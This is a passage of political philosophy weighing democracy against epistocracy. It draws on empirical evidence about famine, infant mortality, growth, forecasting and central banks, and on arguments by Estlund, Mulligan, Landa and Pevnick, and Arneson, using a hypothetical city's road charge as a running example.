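Ines and Paul would both call a cholera outbreak a disaster, even though they may never agree on which road charges are fair. If one form of government prevents such disasters more often than another, Marta can cite that as evidence without taking a side on the road charge.

Estlund lists six "primary bads" that both sides could use to judge a government: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He chose them because they are terrible on any reasonable view of justice, and because they differ enough that a government which avoids them all is probably competent at other things too. He leaves out some things that many people consider worse. A Christian might consider the damnation of souls worse than any famine, but people who don't believe in damnation couldn't accept it as a test of government.

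Disputed judgements can still enter through the definitions. Estlund doesn't count wars that are necessary evils, such as wars of self-defence, so supporters and opponents of the 2003 invasion of Iraq would disagree about whether to count it. There is less dispute about counting famines and epidemics because hardly anyone defends them.

Estlund conjectures that a proper democracy would do far better than a random procedure at avoiding the primary bads. Because these matter so much, he thinks this would support the wider claim that democratic decisions as a whole beat chance when weighted by importance. But a democracy could pass this weighted test and still do much worse than a coin toss on less important matters, such as road charges. Suppose decisions about the primary bads carry 40 per cent of the total weight, and a democracy gets 90 per cent of them right. Its overall score will then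 be above one half if it gets just 24 per cent of everything else right.

He leaves it to empirical researchers to find out how well democracies actually do.

### Famine

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when Britain ruled India. India has had nothing on that scale since it became independent in 1947. In China, perhaps 30 million people died in a famine between 1958 and 1961.

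Sen's explanation is that a government facing elections will lose votes if it lets people starve, and that it learns from newspapers where people are going hungry. In China, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and no newspaper could contradict them. According to Sen, the country's leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. The case is unusually relevant to epistemic democrats because the government lacked information that it would probably have had in a freer country.

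Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin cite possible counterexamples, including the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that fewer people died in these crises, or that Malawi and Niger were young and weak democracies. The second reply is risky because if letting people starve is enough to show that a democracy isn't functioning, Sen's claim becomes true by definition and is no longer evidence of anything.

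Rich countries of any kind rarely have famines, so only poor democracies can test Sen's claim that democracy prevents them. Suppose poor autocracies have a famine in one year out of a hundred, and democracy makes no difference. A poor democracy would then have a 37 per cent chance of going a hundred years without one. Several poor democracies with three hundred years between them would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding famine throughout. India has been a democracy for almost eighty years, which is too short a record to support Sen's claim without evidence from other poor democracies.

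Sen and the economist Jean Drèze also compared India's ordinary death rate with China's. They estimated that India's higher rate meant as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. So a government could avoid every famine and still let more people die. Steady deaths from hunger and disease aren't on Estlund's list, although Ines and Paul would surely agree that they are bad.

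### Infant deaths

Infant mortality includes these less visible deaths. In many poor countries, researchers can measure it by asking mothers about their children, so they don't have to trust a government's own figures.

In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, Kudamatsu (2007) used surveys of this kind from 28 African countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. This rules out the explanation that democracies simply have healthier families. In the version published in 2012, infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points after democratisation, about 12 per cent of the average rate.

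Evidence from across the world is less encouraging. Ramos, Flores and Ross (2020), in *Where has democracy helped the poor?*, examined 61 transitions to democracy and found that the average effect on child deaths was close to zero. Fewer children died after 21 of the transitions, more died after eight, and the other 32 made no measurable difference. Transitions usually helped in Europe, helped or made no difference in Africa and Asia, and made no difference or did harm in Latin America. The usual theories about when democracy helps didn't explain this pattern.

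After countries became democratic, measurable falls in child deaths were more common than measurable rises. This is some support for democracy, but only about a third of transitions were followed by such a fall.

A newer study strengthens the African evidence. Carmen Jacqueline Ho, Marie Christelle Mabeu and Roland Pongou used data on 3.8 million African births between 1960 and 2016 to compare twins, who are more likely to die, with babies born singly. According to PoliSciData's *Democracy Narrows Infant Mortality Gap in Africa, Study Shows*, democracy narrowed the gap in mortality between them, even among children in the same family. The researchers think this is probably because democratic governments provided more basic services. The gap would also narrow if single babies did worse, but together with Kudamatsu's result, the study suggests that democracy has helped vulnerable babies in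 Africa, though it doesn't change the finding for Latin America.

### Growth

Economic growth is less widely accepted as a standard than survival, but most people would want their country to be richer if nothing else changed. Democracies are richer on average, though this could be because wealth helps democracy survive. Countries also tend to become democratic during a slump, so researchers could easily mistake the recovery for an effect of democracy.

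Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tried to solve both problems. They followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. They compared countries that democratised with countries that had similar recent growth but didn't. After 25 years, the new democracies had about 20 per cent more income per person than they would otherwise have had. Two other methods gave similar results. One used the fact that democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, so changes in neighbouring countries partly predict when a country will change.

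Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reanalysed the same data. The original model assumed that worldwide economic trends affect every country equally, and that every country's income adjusts to shocks in the same way. When Pesaran and Smith relaxed these assumptions, most of the effect disappeared. The ranges below are 95 per cent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

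| What may differ between countries | Countries | Long-run gain in income | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trends nor adjustment (the original model) | 175 | 21% | 7% to 35% |
| The effect of worldwide trends | 148 | 6% | −1% to 13% |
| Trends and adjustment | 148 | 6% | 0% to 12% |
| Trends, adjustment and the effect of democracy | 73 | 4% | −2% to 10% |

The last row covers only countries that moved into or out of democracy during the period, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. All four estimates are positive, but democracy's estimated effect on growth is much smaller under the looser models than in the original study.

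Other corrections raise or lower the estimate. Chen and colleagues (2019) removed a statistical bias from the original method and got a substantially larger effect. Eberhardt's *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment* showed that dropping a few observations could change the result, and used a more flexible method that gave about half the original effect. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) adds that countries often change their foreign alliances when they become democratic. Allowing for this reduces the estimated effect of democracy, mostly in the early years, while a separate benefit of democracy appears more slowly.

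The small number of countries limits what any of these methods can achieve. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, counts more than 1,100 studies of democracy's effects since 2000. He simulated the standard method and found that democracy would have to make countries about 16 per cent richer for researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect were 5 per cent, they would detect it only about one time in seven, and any statistically significant estimate would be at least 11 per cent, more than double the true effect. For civil war, which is close to one of Estlund's primary bads, democracy would have to cut the risk by 80 per cent for researchers to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

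Combining many studies reduces this problem. Doucouliagos and Ulubasoglu (2006) pooled 470 estimates from 81 papers and concluded that democracy had no direct effect on growth. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni (2020), in *Does democracy cause growth?*, pooled 188 studies and found a positive effect, about a third as large as the effect of education and skills. The newest review, Iwasaki (2026), in *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited*, covers 1,841 estimates published since 2000 and finds a small positive association that varies greatly between regions. The higher of its two main figures is a correlation of 0.033, which corresponds to about a thousandth of the variation in growth that other factors leave unexplained.

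A shared standard can also produce evidence against democracy. Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, found that more democratic countries had slower economic growth between 2001 and 2019 and recorded more Covid-19 deaths in 2020. To test for cause and effect, they used historical facts that helped shape today's governments, such as how many European settlers died in each colony. This method works only if those facts affect recent growth through democracy alone. Colonial history has affected so much else that this is hard to believe, and Narita and Sudo concede that none of their five measures is ideal. Their central estimate implies that the difference in democracy between China and the United States lowers US growth by about six percentage points a year. That is most of the gap between the two countries' growth rates, although China began the period much poorer and so had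 far more room to catch up.

Governments also produce many of the statistics. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* describes how the economist Luis Martinez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night. His results suggest that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7. After 25 years, a country that did this would appear 19 per cent richer than it was. Growth studies that rely on official figures may therefore underrate democracy. Narita and Sudo similarly warn that some governments may have under-reported Covid deaths.

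Some governments also fall between democracy and autocracy. Campos (2026), in *The Political U*, treats these hybrid regimes as a separate type and finds that they last almost 15 years on average. A study with only two categories has to count each hybrid regime as a democracy or an autocracy, and its results may depend on that classification.

Economists disagree about all this as persistently as Ines and Paul disagree about the road charge. But the economists' disputes are about trends, alliances and official statistics, which they can argue over without first deciding what a just society looks like. The evidence constraint allows such disputes.

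### Forecasting

Owen can look for similar evidence about experts in the record of their forecasts.

The early results counted against him. In Tetlock's twenty-year study, simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, usually made more accurate predictions than the experts. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, while those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves did better.

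Tetlock then helped to run a forecasting project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015, it competed in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, wars and changes in leadership, and most questions had a clear answer within a year. The organisers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

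Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters. They stayed well ahead the next year, when their scores should have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Training people in probability, putting them in teams and combining their forecasts improved accuracy.

This is very good evidence that some people judge political events better than others, and that anyone can find out who they are without taking a side on policy. It supports Owen's general idea more than his choice of panel, because the superforecasters were volunteers whose forecasts had proved accurate, and few were professional experts on the questions they answered. The benefit of combining forecasts also supports Marta's case, since a referendum combines many people's judgements.

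Later research gives Owen more reason for caution. In a study published in 2023, Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked teams of social scientists to forecast trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction in the United States. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of ordinary people. Teams with expertise in the subject they were forecasting did somewhat better.

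Forecasts about the worst disasters are harder to check. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Months of discussion hardly brought the groups closer. Nobody can yet say which group was more accurate, and a good record of forecasting events a few months ahead, such as elections, isn't strong evidence of accuracy about events decades away.

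### Inflation

Central banks are better evidence for Owen than forecasts, because they make decisions. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Alesina and Summers found no sign that low inflation in countries with independent banks came with slower growth or higher unemployment.

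However, countries where people dislike inflation may both keep it low and give their central banks independence. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, for example. The economist Adam Posen argued that the important factor was a financial sector that opposed inflation and had enough political power to defend an independent bank. If he is right, a country that copied Germany's banking law but lacked such a financial sector wouldn't get the same low inflation.

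Later studies haven't settled the matter. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies in 2010 and found that central bank independence reduced inflation, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But when they analyzed more than 100 countries separately and let the effect vary between them, they found no general relationship. The evidence for democracy weakened similarly when Pesaran and Smith allowed for differences between countries.

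Limits on politicians' power may partly explain such differences. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson argued in 2008 that making a central bank independent helps most where these limits are moderate. Politicians under weak limits can ignore the new law, and policy under strong limits was probably reasonable already. So an expert body's success may depend on courts and parliaments that protect it.

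Independent central banks can also miss their own inflation targets. In 2022 inflation passed 9 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in the euro area, though both central banks aimed for 2 per cent. It passed 80 per cent in Turkey, whose president had pressed the central bank to cut interest rates. A single year affected by a pandemic and a war proves little, but the comparison fits the view that independence helps.

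Owen can therefore reasonably claim that appointed experts often control inflation better than politicians do. The claim covers one task, which elected governments gave central banks and could take back. It doesn't show that the banks struck the right balance between inflation and jobs, and it provides very little evidence about whether economists would judge a road charge better than the city's residents.

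### Evidence for the choice the city faces

Marta's evidence has a similar gap. The studies of famine, mortality and growth compare countries that hold competitive elections with countries that don't. Owen's panel and Ruth's restricted referendum would both operate in a city that has newspapers, opposition parties and an elected national parliament. The studies give Marta a good reason to oppose abolishing elections, but they don't estimate *d*, the panel's advantage over the referendum.

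These studies are more relevant to Bell and Bai, who would give unelected leaders much more power. The match is still imperfect, because Bai's untested system would keep an elected lower house, unlike many of the autocracies they cover.

Ruth might use Sen's evidence too, since her scheme would keep the newspapers and competitive elections that he credits with preventing famine. But Ireland in the 1840s elected members to the British parliament and had newspapers that reported the hunger, and about a million people still died. Very few Irish people could vote. The case isn't a close test of her proposal, because Britain restricted the vote by property, not knowledge, and Irish members were a minority in parliament. It does suggest that a free press and elections may not protect people whose votes don't count.

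Better evidence comes from cases in which more people gained an effective vote. Grant Miller found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent after American states gave women the vote, as politicians spent more on public health. Thomas Fujiwara studied Brazil's change from paper ballots to electronic voting in the 1990s. People who read poorly had trouble filling in the paper ballots, and officials had to discard many of their votes. The new machines in effect gave the vote to many less educated citizens. Governments then spent more on health care, and less educated mothers, but not more educated ones, had more prenatal visits and a smaller share of underweight babies.

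Fujiwara's study examines nearly the reverse of Ruth's proposal, because the people who gained an effective vote were disproportionately those whom a written test would exclude. It meets the evidence constraint better than most arguments about exclusion, since Ruth also values infant health. She can reply that the money came from other services, whose losses the study doesn't measure, and that a difficult ballot paper doesn't measure political knowledge. Both replies are reasonable, but neither is evidence that excluding people produces better results.

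Defenders of exclusion have hardly any data of their own. American states used literacy tests, but registrars applied them dishonestly to keep black citizens from voting, so their record is better evidence of racism than of how an honest test would work. Estlund accepts that people could in principle judge an epistocracy by the primary bads too, but he thinks that in practice they would have to rely on disputed expectations about how it would perform. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* reports Estlund's conjecture that democracies would beat chance but probably do worse than epistocracies. This concession is generous, because nobody has measured how an epistocracy performs.

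Shared standards also become less useful as decisions get closer to ordinary politics. *The Problem of Political Credibility* (Williams, 2022) considers several standards that might seem acceptable to all and finds that reasonable people dispute how to apply them. For example, one might call a policy good if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and actually do so. The city could refund Ines's road charge, but if she takes the bus instead and loses an hour with her children each night, she may not think money makes up for it. If she sets the compensation herself, she can ask for so much that the city drops the charge, but if the council sets it, she may still be worse off.

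A standard based on total benefits has a similar problem, because people disagree about how to weigh present losses against future gains. Williams thinks citizens can be more confident about whether a government avoids harm and keeps the peace. They can see that nearly everyone settles disputes by voting instead of fighting. But that standard wouldn't help the city choose between Marta's referendum and Owen's panel, since neither is likely to cause a riot.

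All three can appeal to evidence that both sides would accept, but so far it supports them to different degrees. Marta has fairly good evidence that elections and a free press help prevent famine, and weaker evidence that they modestly increase growth. Owen has good evidence that some people forecast better than others, and reasonable evidence that independent central banks restrain inflation. Ruth has almost no evidence comparing her proposed electorate with the one she wants to replace, and the most similar cases count against her.

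She could start gathering such evidence without taking away anyone's vote. At the next referendum, the city could invite everyone to take her test anonymously and forecast how much the charge would cut exhaust fumes and how many night workers would pay it. Two years later, it could compare the forecasts of those who passed with everyone else's. If those who passed were much more accurate, Marta would have to accept the result. Ines could still ask why people who are good at predicting exhaust fumes should decide what is fair to porters.

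## Must a claim to rule be acceptable to those who are ruled?

Suppose the city runs that experiment, and the residents who passed Ruth's test forecast the effects of the charge far better than everyone else. Marta admits that they would probably make better decisions on their own. She can still reject Ruth's proposal to let only those residents vote, on the grounds that knowing what the city should do doesn't give anyone the right to decide for the rest. Many democrats think this reply breaks the parity between the two sides, because it counts against Owen and Ruth but not against equal votes.

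### The expert and the boss

The best-known version of this reply is Estlund's. He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know them better than others. But he thinks that inferring that those people should rule commits the "expert/boss fallacy", and he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than her patient about his heart, yet her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to command needs another source, and it is tempting to think that expertise could be that source.

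Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by commanding them, and legitimacy as the moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. If the road charge has authority, Ines has a duty to pay it, and if it has legitimacy, the city may fine her for not paying. An accurate traffic forecast doesn't give the city authority or legitimacy. Similarly, Estlund thinks that, within limits, a jailer shouldn't release a prisoner convicted in a proper trial, even if the jailer is right that the jury made a mistake.

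Estlund's point is hard to dispute as logic, but it applies to crowds as much as to experts. If 100,000 voters are more likely than Ines to be right about the charge, it doesn't follow that they may make her pay it. Marta, Owen and Ruth all assumed that being more reliable gives a procedure a claim to decide. Estlund's point challenges all three, so he needs a further argument to show that it is a problem only for Owen and Ruth.

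### Which objections count

Estlund also argues for a requirement on how people may justify political power. Demanding a justification that everyone accepts would be too strict, because a racist could then veto equal rights. He therefore divides points of view into qualified and disqualified ones, and requires only that a justification be acceptable to all the qualified ones. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, his two examples of disqualified objections are that an arrangement doesn't make the objector king and that it gives too much power to the fairies.

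A view can be qualified without being true. Estlund thinks that even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be wrong, but their objection would still be qualified.

Ruth's proposal fails this requirement because it rests on what Estlund calls an invidious comparison, a claim that some citizens would rule more wisely than others. Reasonable people can reject any such claim, for example because they suspect educated voters share biases that outweigh their knowledge. Estlund doesn't have to show that the suspicion is correct. Mill, whose plural voting proposal is Estlund's main target, seems to have accepted a similar requirement. He wrote that extra influence must rest on grounds that the person with less influence "can comprehend".

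Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, says any possible qualified objection defeats a justification, even if nobody raises it. People change their minds, and he sees no good reason to hold middle-aged citizens to terms they accepted in college. So the approval of every resident today wouldn't be enough to justify Owen's panel, because some of them might reasonably come to object.

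Estlund admits that he offers little positive argument for the requirement. He calls it a "provisional leap", a step a theorist takes to see how good the resulting theory is. Darwin similarly relied on inheritance without good evidence of how it worked. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but it gives Ruth no reason to accept the requirement if she finds it implausible. Estlund also holds that the requirement applies to itself, so it fails if it is unacceptable from any qualified point of view. He says that it is acceptable from all of them. But some philosophers think that only the results of a form of government matter, and it is hard to disqualify their view in the way that one might disqualify worries about fairies.

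### Mulligan's viability constraint

Mulligan accepts the requirement for the sake of argument and replies that Estlund's objection proves too much. His argument has five steps:

1. A sound objection of this kind must leave at least one plausible political arrangement standing. Mulligan calls this the viability constraint.
2. Democracy has the best chance of surviving, so an objection that defeats both epistocracy and democracy violates the constraint.
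3. Estlund's objection defeats epistocracy because someone could reasonably believe that educated voters have biases which outweigh the benefits of their education.
4. Someone could just as reasonably believe that ordinary voters have biases which outweigh the benefits of their numbers.
5. So the objection defeats democracy too, and is therefore unsound.

Mulligan illustrates the benefit of having many voters by comparing them with a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time. The jury theorem implies that a majority vote is more reliable than the despot if there are more than 2,633 independent voters who are each right 52 per cent of the time. But if bias reduces each voter's chance of being right to 48 per cent, a majority vote in a group of that size will be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

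Mulligan offers two reasons to suspect such a bias. One is the survey evidence that voters make systematic mistakes about economics. The other is racial prejudice, which several studies found cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in the 2008 presidential election. People can dispute whether these biases outweigh the benefits of having many voters, but Mulligan needs only a reasonable suspicion. He points out that he has more evidence than Estlund requires, since Estlund lets people object to biases that nobody can test for or even name.

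The first step is open to challenge. If no government meets a standard of legitimacy, the standard may be too strict, or it may be that no government is legitimate. An anarchist would draw the second conclusion. Mulligan recognises this, but replies that Estlund and most other people assume that some government can be legitimate. That is a fair reply to Estlund, though it wouldn't persuade the anarchist.

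The second step is weaker. The fourth step counts only against a defence of democracy that relies on how well voters decide. If Marta can justify equal votes in some other way, democracy remains defensible and Estlund's objection passes the viability test. Estlund took this approach in *Why Not Epistocracy?* He conceded that comparing citizens' wisdom cannot justify either equal or unequal votes beyond reasonable dispute, so a defence of equal votes would have to appeal to something else, such as fairness or equal respect.

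Estlund can't rely on fairness alone, however. A coin toss is perfectly fair, but nobody thinks it could justify a law, so his epistemic proceduralism also requires democracy to perform better than chance in a way that is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Mulligan's argument therefore works against Estlund's full theory, but not against a democrat who makes no claim about democracy's reliability.

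Mulligan sees three possible responses. People could keep Estlund's loose standard of reasonableness and become anarchists, or they could give up the acceptability requirement and justify governments by consent or by results. He prefers the third, which is to tighten the standard so that an objection counts only if some evidence supports it. He doesn't work out the details, but in the city this would rule out a general suspicion that every educated electorate has some hidden bias. It might still allow the objection that night workers would pass Ruth's test at half the rate of other adults.

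He also applies the constraint to his own side and concludes that epistocrats can't rule out democracy by pointing to voters' biases. On this point, his view matches the parity claim.

### Do equal votes avoid the comparison?

Marta can give Ines and Paul one vote each without claiming that they are equally wise, but her argument for doing so may still rely on a contested comparison.

Suppose she says that equal votes are the most reliable way to decide. If voters judge independently and the city knows each voter's competence *p*, the most reliable method is to give each vote a weight of

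ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A voter who is right 60 per cent of the time should get a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 55 per cent of the time should get 0.20, so the first should have about two votes to the second's one, much as Mill proposed. Equal weights are best if everyone is equally competent, or if the city has no idea who is more competent. Ruth says that her test gives the city some idea of who is more competent. To defend equal votes as the most reliable method, Marta has to deny that claim, and reasonable people disagree about it.

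She could claim only that voters do better than chance. But in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, Estlund (1997) admits that any criteria for deciding whether the average voter beats chance would be as controversial as the qualifications of a moral expert. He tries to avoid the problem by describing the conditions of a good discussion instead of the people in it. For example, every adult may take part, and people judge an argument without regard to who makes it. They also come from varied backgrounds, and are healthy and safe enough to spare some time for politics. He suggests that discussion under these conditions usually helps, and someone can say so without calling any citizen wiser than another.

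This avoids ranking people, but it still compares a procedure with a coin toss. If Victor thinks referendums do no better than chance, he will reject the comparison. If his view is qualified, Marta can't use the claim that the referendum beats chance. If it is disqualified, Estlund needs to explain why doubting voters is less reasonable than doubting people who have passed a test.

The ban on ranking people also applies to some of Marta's favourite arguments. Estlund imagines a country that gives rural people fewer votes to give them more time to farm. A critic might say the country will decide worse without their special perspective. Estlund rules this out as another invidious comparison, since rural life might also bring limitations that offset the insight. He says the same about the idea that victims of injustice understand justice better than others. Under this rule, Marta can't defend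 Ines's vote by saying that porters know something about fairness that economists don't.

The ban allows some schemes that aren't democratic in the usual sense. López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, for example, excludes most people by chance, so nobody has to judge who is wiser.

### Elected people rule too

Estlund's contrast works best for referendums, but most democracies leave nearly all their decisions to elected politicians. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick argue that these politicians rule over other citizens because they have wide freedom between elections. Representative democracy therefore can't be defended as a system in which nobody rules over anyone. Landa and Pevnick think its defenders should present it as a special kind of epistocracy that can produce unusually competent rulers while avoiding the standard objections.

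It could do this partly by changing the people it puts in office. Suppose the city has a council of nine. If each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way, a councillor's vote decides the result about 27 per cent of the time. In a referendum with 100,001 voters, one person's vote would decide the result about 0.25 per cent of the time. The councillor is roughly a hundred times as likely to make the difference, and so has a much better reason to read the traffic forecast.

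Power of this kind could also tempt a councillor to use it for her own benefit. Landa and Pevnick rely on elections to discourage that, since she will lose her seat if voters dislike the results of her decisions. Voters don't need to know which policies work, because it is easier to see that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it. They may not even need to pay close attention, because if journalists could easily expose a bad councillor, she has a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching her.

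Elections may also select better people. James Madison thought a well-designed system would "refine and enlarge the public views" by passing them through a chosen body of citizens, but he warned that corrupt candidates might win instead. Landa and Pevnick add that repeated elections let voters correct their mistakes, so bad officials become rarer over time.

Landa and Pevnick argue that this kind of epistocracy avoids both objections to Ruth's. The incentives of office would improve any reasonably able person, so people don't have to agree in advance on who is wisest. If officials turn out to share a bias, voters can replace them with people from outside the group. Landa and Pevnick describe what well-designed institutions could do, and they say many existing democracies fall short.

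The second answer depends on voters recognising a bad result. That is plausible for a recession, but if the council introduces the road charge, Paul will see a success and Ines will see a reason to vote the council out. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that people may keep disagreeing about what counts as bias, and reply that referendums have the same problem. They are right, but then their claim about competent rulers faces the evidence constraint, just as Marta's does.

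They also conclude that referendums may be only a second-best substitute for good representative government, so a defence of elected councils could count against the open vote Marta wants.

The words "democracy" and "elite rule" run together several differences between the arrangements the city might choose:

| Arrangement | Do some people get more formal power? | Does the city rank people's judgement to decide who gets it? | Can all adults vote them out? |
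|---|---|---|---|
| Open referendum | No | No | There is nobody to vote out |
| Elected council | Yes | No, voters choose | Yes |
| Expert panel | Yes | Yes | Only through whoever appoints it |
| Referendum limited by a test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enfranchisement lottery | Yes, for one vote | No | No, but the next draw replaces them |

An elected council is a small elite by ordinary standards. It differs from Ruth's electorate in that the people it rules choose its members by equal votes and can remove them. Voters may well compare the candidates' wisdom, and those who backed the losers will disagree with the comparison, but nobody has officially told Ines that her judgement is worth less than Paul's.

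### Is equality the default?

Estlund gives another reason to treat the two sides differently. Majority rule subjects the minority to the majority on each decision, but giving some citizens more votes than others also puts people "formally and permanently" under the rule of their fellow citizens. He thinks this additional subjection needs its own justification, and that without one, citizens should have equal votes.

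The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made a similar point about dividing a cake among ten people. If each gets a tenth, nobody asks for a reason, but if one gets more, the others will want to know why. Thomas Christiano, whom Landa and Pevnick quote, argues that nobody can publicly demonstrate superior competence, so people with less power would have reason to believe that society was neglecting their interests.

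Mulligan makes four objections to treating democracy as the default. First, Estlund defines democracy as the actual collective authorisation of laws by the people subject to them, and Mill's plural voting seems to fit that definition because everyone has a vote. Second, majority rule leaves people under the power of officials they didn't choose, such as the administrators of federal agencies, whose rules can carry criminal penalties. Third, if coercion is what needs justifying, the natural default is no government at all. Fourth, democracy can be insulting too. Mulligan, who served in the military and the CIA, resents hearing prominent figures on the American right call people with his views cowards and idiots.

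Estlund can easily answer the first objection by saying that the default is one vote each. The last isn't very strong, since people would still insult each other in Ruth's city. The objection about anarchy is better, because Marta's referendum also makes Ines pay and so needs a justification too. But Estlund can answer that Ruth's scheme needs every justification that Marta's needs, plus one for the ranking.

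Permanence matters less than Estlund's wording suggests. Ruth could let people retake her test every year, so that nobody was excluded permanently. Landa and Pevnick imagine a country that gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. The rulers would change, but the scheme would still be open to the same objections, because people would still find the official ranking hard to accept.

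Yet almost everyone accepts one such ranking, which keeps children from voting. In a note to *Why Not Epistocracy?* Estlund says he is inclined to defend excluding children, but he grants that it raises an important challenge to his argument, which he leaves for another occasion. One could say that childhood is different because everyone passes through it, so nobody has less power than anyone else over a whole life. That would explain why the exclusion is fair to children, but not how the city may use a judgement of competence at all if such judgements are not allowed.

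Estlund doesn't insist on strict equality either, and he calls equal voting a "questionable ideal". He isn't sure he would want to reject the extra voting power of judges, legislators or people in small American states. Rhode Island elects as many senators as New York, so each of its residents has about eighteen times a New Yorker's share of the Senate.

Some of his opponents deny that fairness requires universal equal suffrage. Brennan (2018), in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, argues that fair procedures need not include equal votes, since a lottery or a coin toss also treats everyone alike. In earlier work that Landa and Pevnick quote, Brennan accepted that restricting the vote was unjust, but only about as unjust as a minimum voting age. He thought universal suffrage was worse because it lets incompetent people impose their decisions on everyone else, like a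 court that enforces a verdict it knows came from incompetent jurors.

How much the default matters depends on how strong it is. In a civil trial the claimant has to show that her case is more likely than not to be true, while in a criminal trial the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If equality is only a starting point, Ruth could overcome it with fairly good evidence that her electorate would decide better. Estlund's requirement is closer to the criminal standard, since one reasonable objection is enough to defeat her proposal. There is a moral case for such caution, because disenfranchising people is a serious step and governments have often done it for bad reasons. But then Ruth loses because of the burden of proof, before anyone has compared the two electorates.

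### No right to a share of power

The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that there is any such default. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, he agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks a democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. He defends the same instrumental view in *The Supposed Right to a Democratic Say* (2009).

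Arneson argues that because political power is power over other people, a claim to it has to rest on what it does for everyone it affects. Berlin's cake is a poor comparison, because someone who eats a slice isn't deciding what happens to the other guests. Cities license pilots and surgeons by competence because they too have power over others, and nobody thinks that failing the pilot's exam deprives a person of an equal share of flying.

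An obvious reply is that people value living in a community of equals, and that taking away someone's vote destroys it. According to *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a summary of Arneson's 2004 essay, he would answer that people may be equal in some ways but differ greatly in the ways that matter here: how much effort they put into politics, how well they work out what justice requires and how well they persuade others. The case for giving everyone a say must therefore be instrumental, for example that it prevents corrupt elites from abusing their power.

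This answer overlooks that Ines's vote gives her a little protection from Paul's power over her, as well as a little power over him. She can reasonably want that protection even if he judges better than she does, much as someone in court may want her own lawyer even if she trusts the judge. Arneson could reply that protection is itself a result, and count it in democracy's favour. But part of its value may lie in Ines having it herself, whether or not her life goes better, and he has to deny that this part counts.

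If Arneson is right, the moral asymmetry disappears. Marta, Owen and Ruth would each have to show that their arrangement gives better results, and equality would give Marta no initial advantage. Ruth wouldn't gain much from this, because her scheme has almost no track record. Arneson's view also makes it harder to say what is wrong with excluding Ines if doing so improves the city's decisions very slightly.

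### An epistemic difference or a moral one?

If the asymmetry stands, it is moral. Estlund argues that the city may not act on *d*, the difference in reliability between the two procedures, when reasonable people dispute that difference. His objection doesn't change *d* itself. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that some people would rule more wisely than others, so his objection can't also be evidence that they would rule worse.

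Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, separates the question of how disagreement should affect a person's own beliefs from the questions of how she should treat people who disagree with her and how a political community should manage its disagreements. This debate often mixes them up. Edenberg thinks that Rawls, from whom Estlund took the idea of general acceptability, was right to address the last question without answering the first. If she is right, Paul could be certain that Ruth's voters are wiser and still think that the city has no right to put them in charge.

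However, the moral principle does depend on what people can show each other. Estlund's objection works only while doubts about Ruth's voters remain reasonable. If those who passed her test made better forecasts at thirty referendums in a row, nobody could reasonably deny that they were better forecasters. Residents could still reasonably deny that these voters were better judges of what the city owes its porters, because no forecast tests that. So the objection is strongest on questions of value, where the evidence constraint also makes it hardest to show that a procedure is reliable.

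Marta can therefore argue that the city shouldn't take away Ines's vote even if it would decide better without her, but she can't use the same argument to persuade Ines that the referendum was right about the charge.

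## Can either form of rule be defended without claiming reliable decisions?

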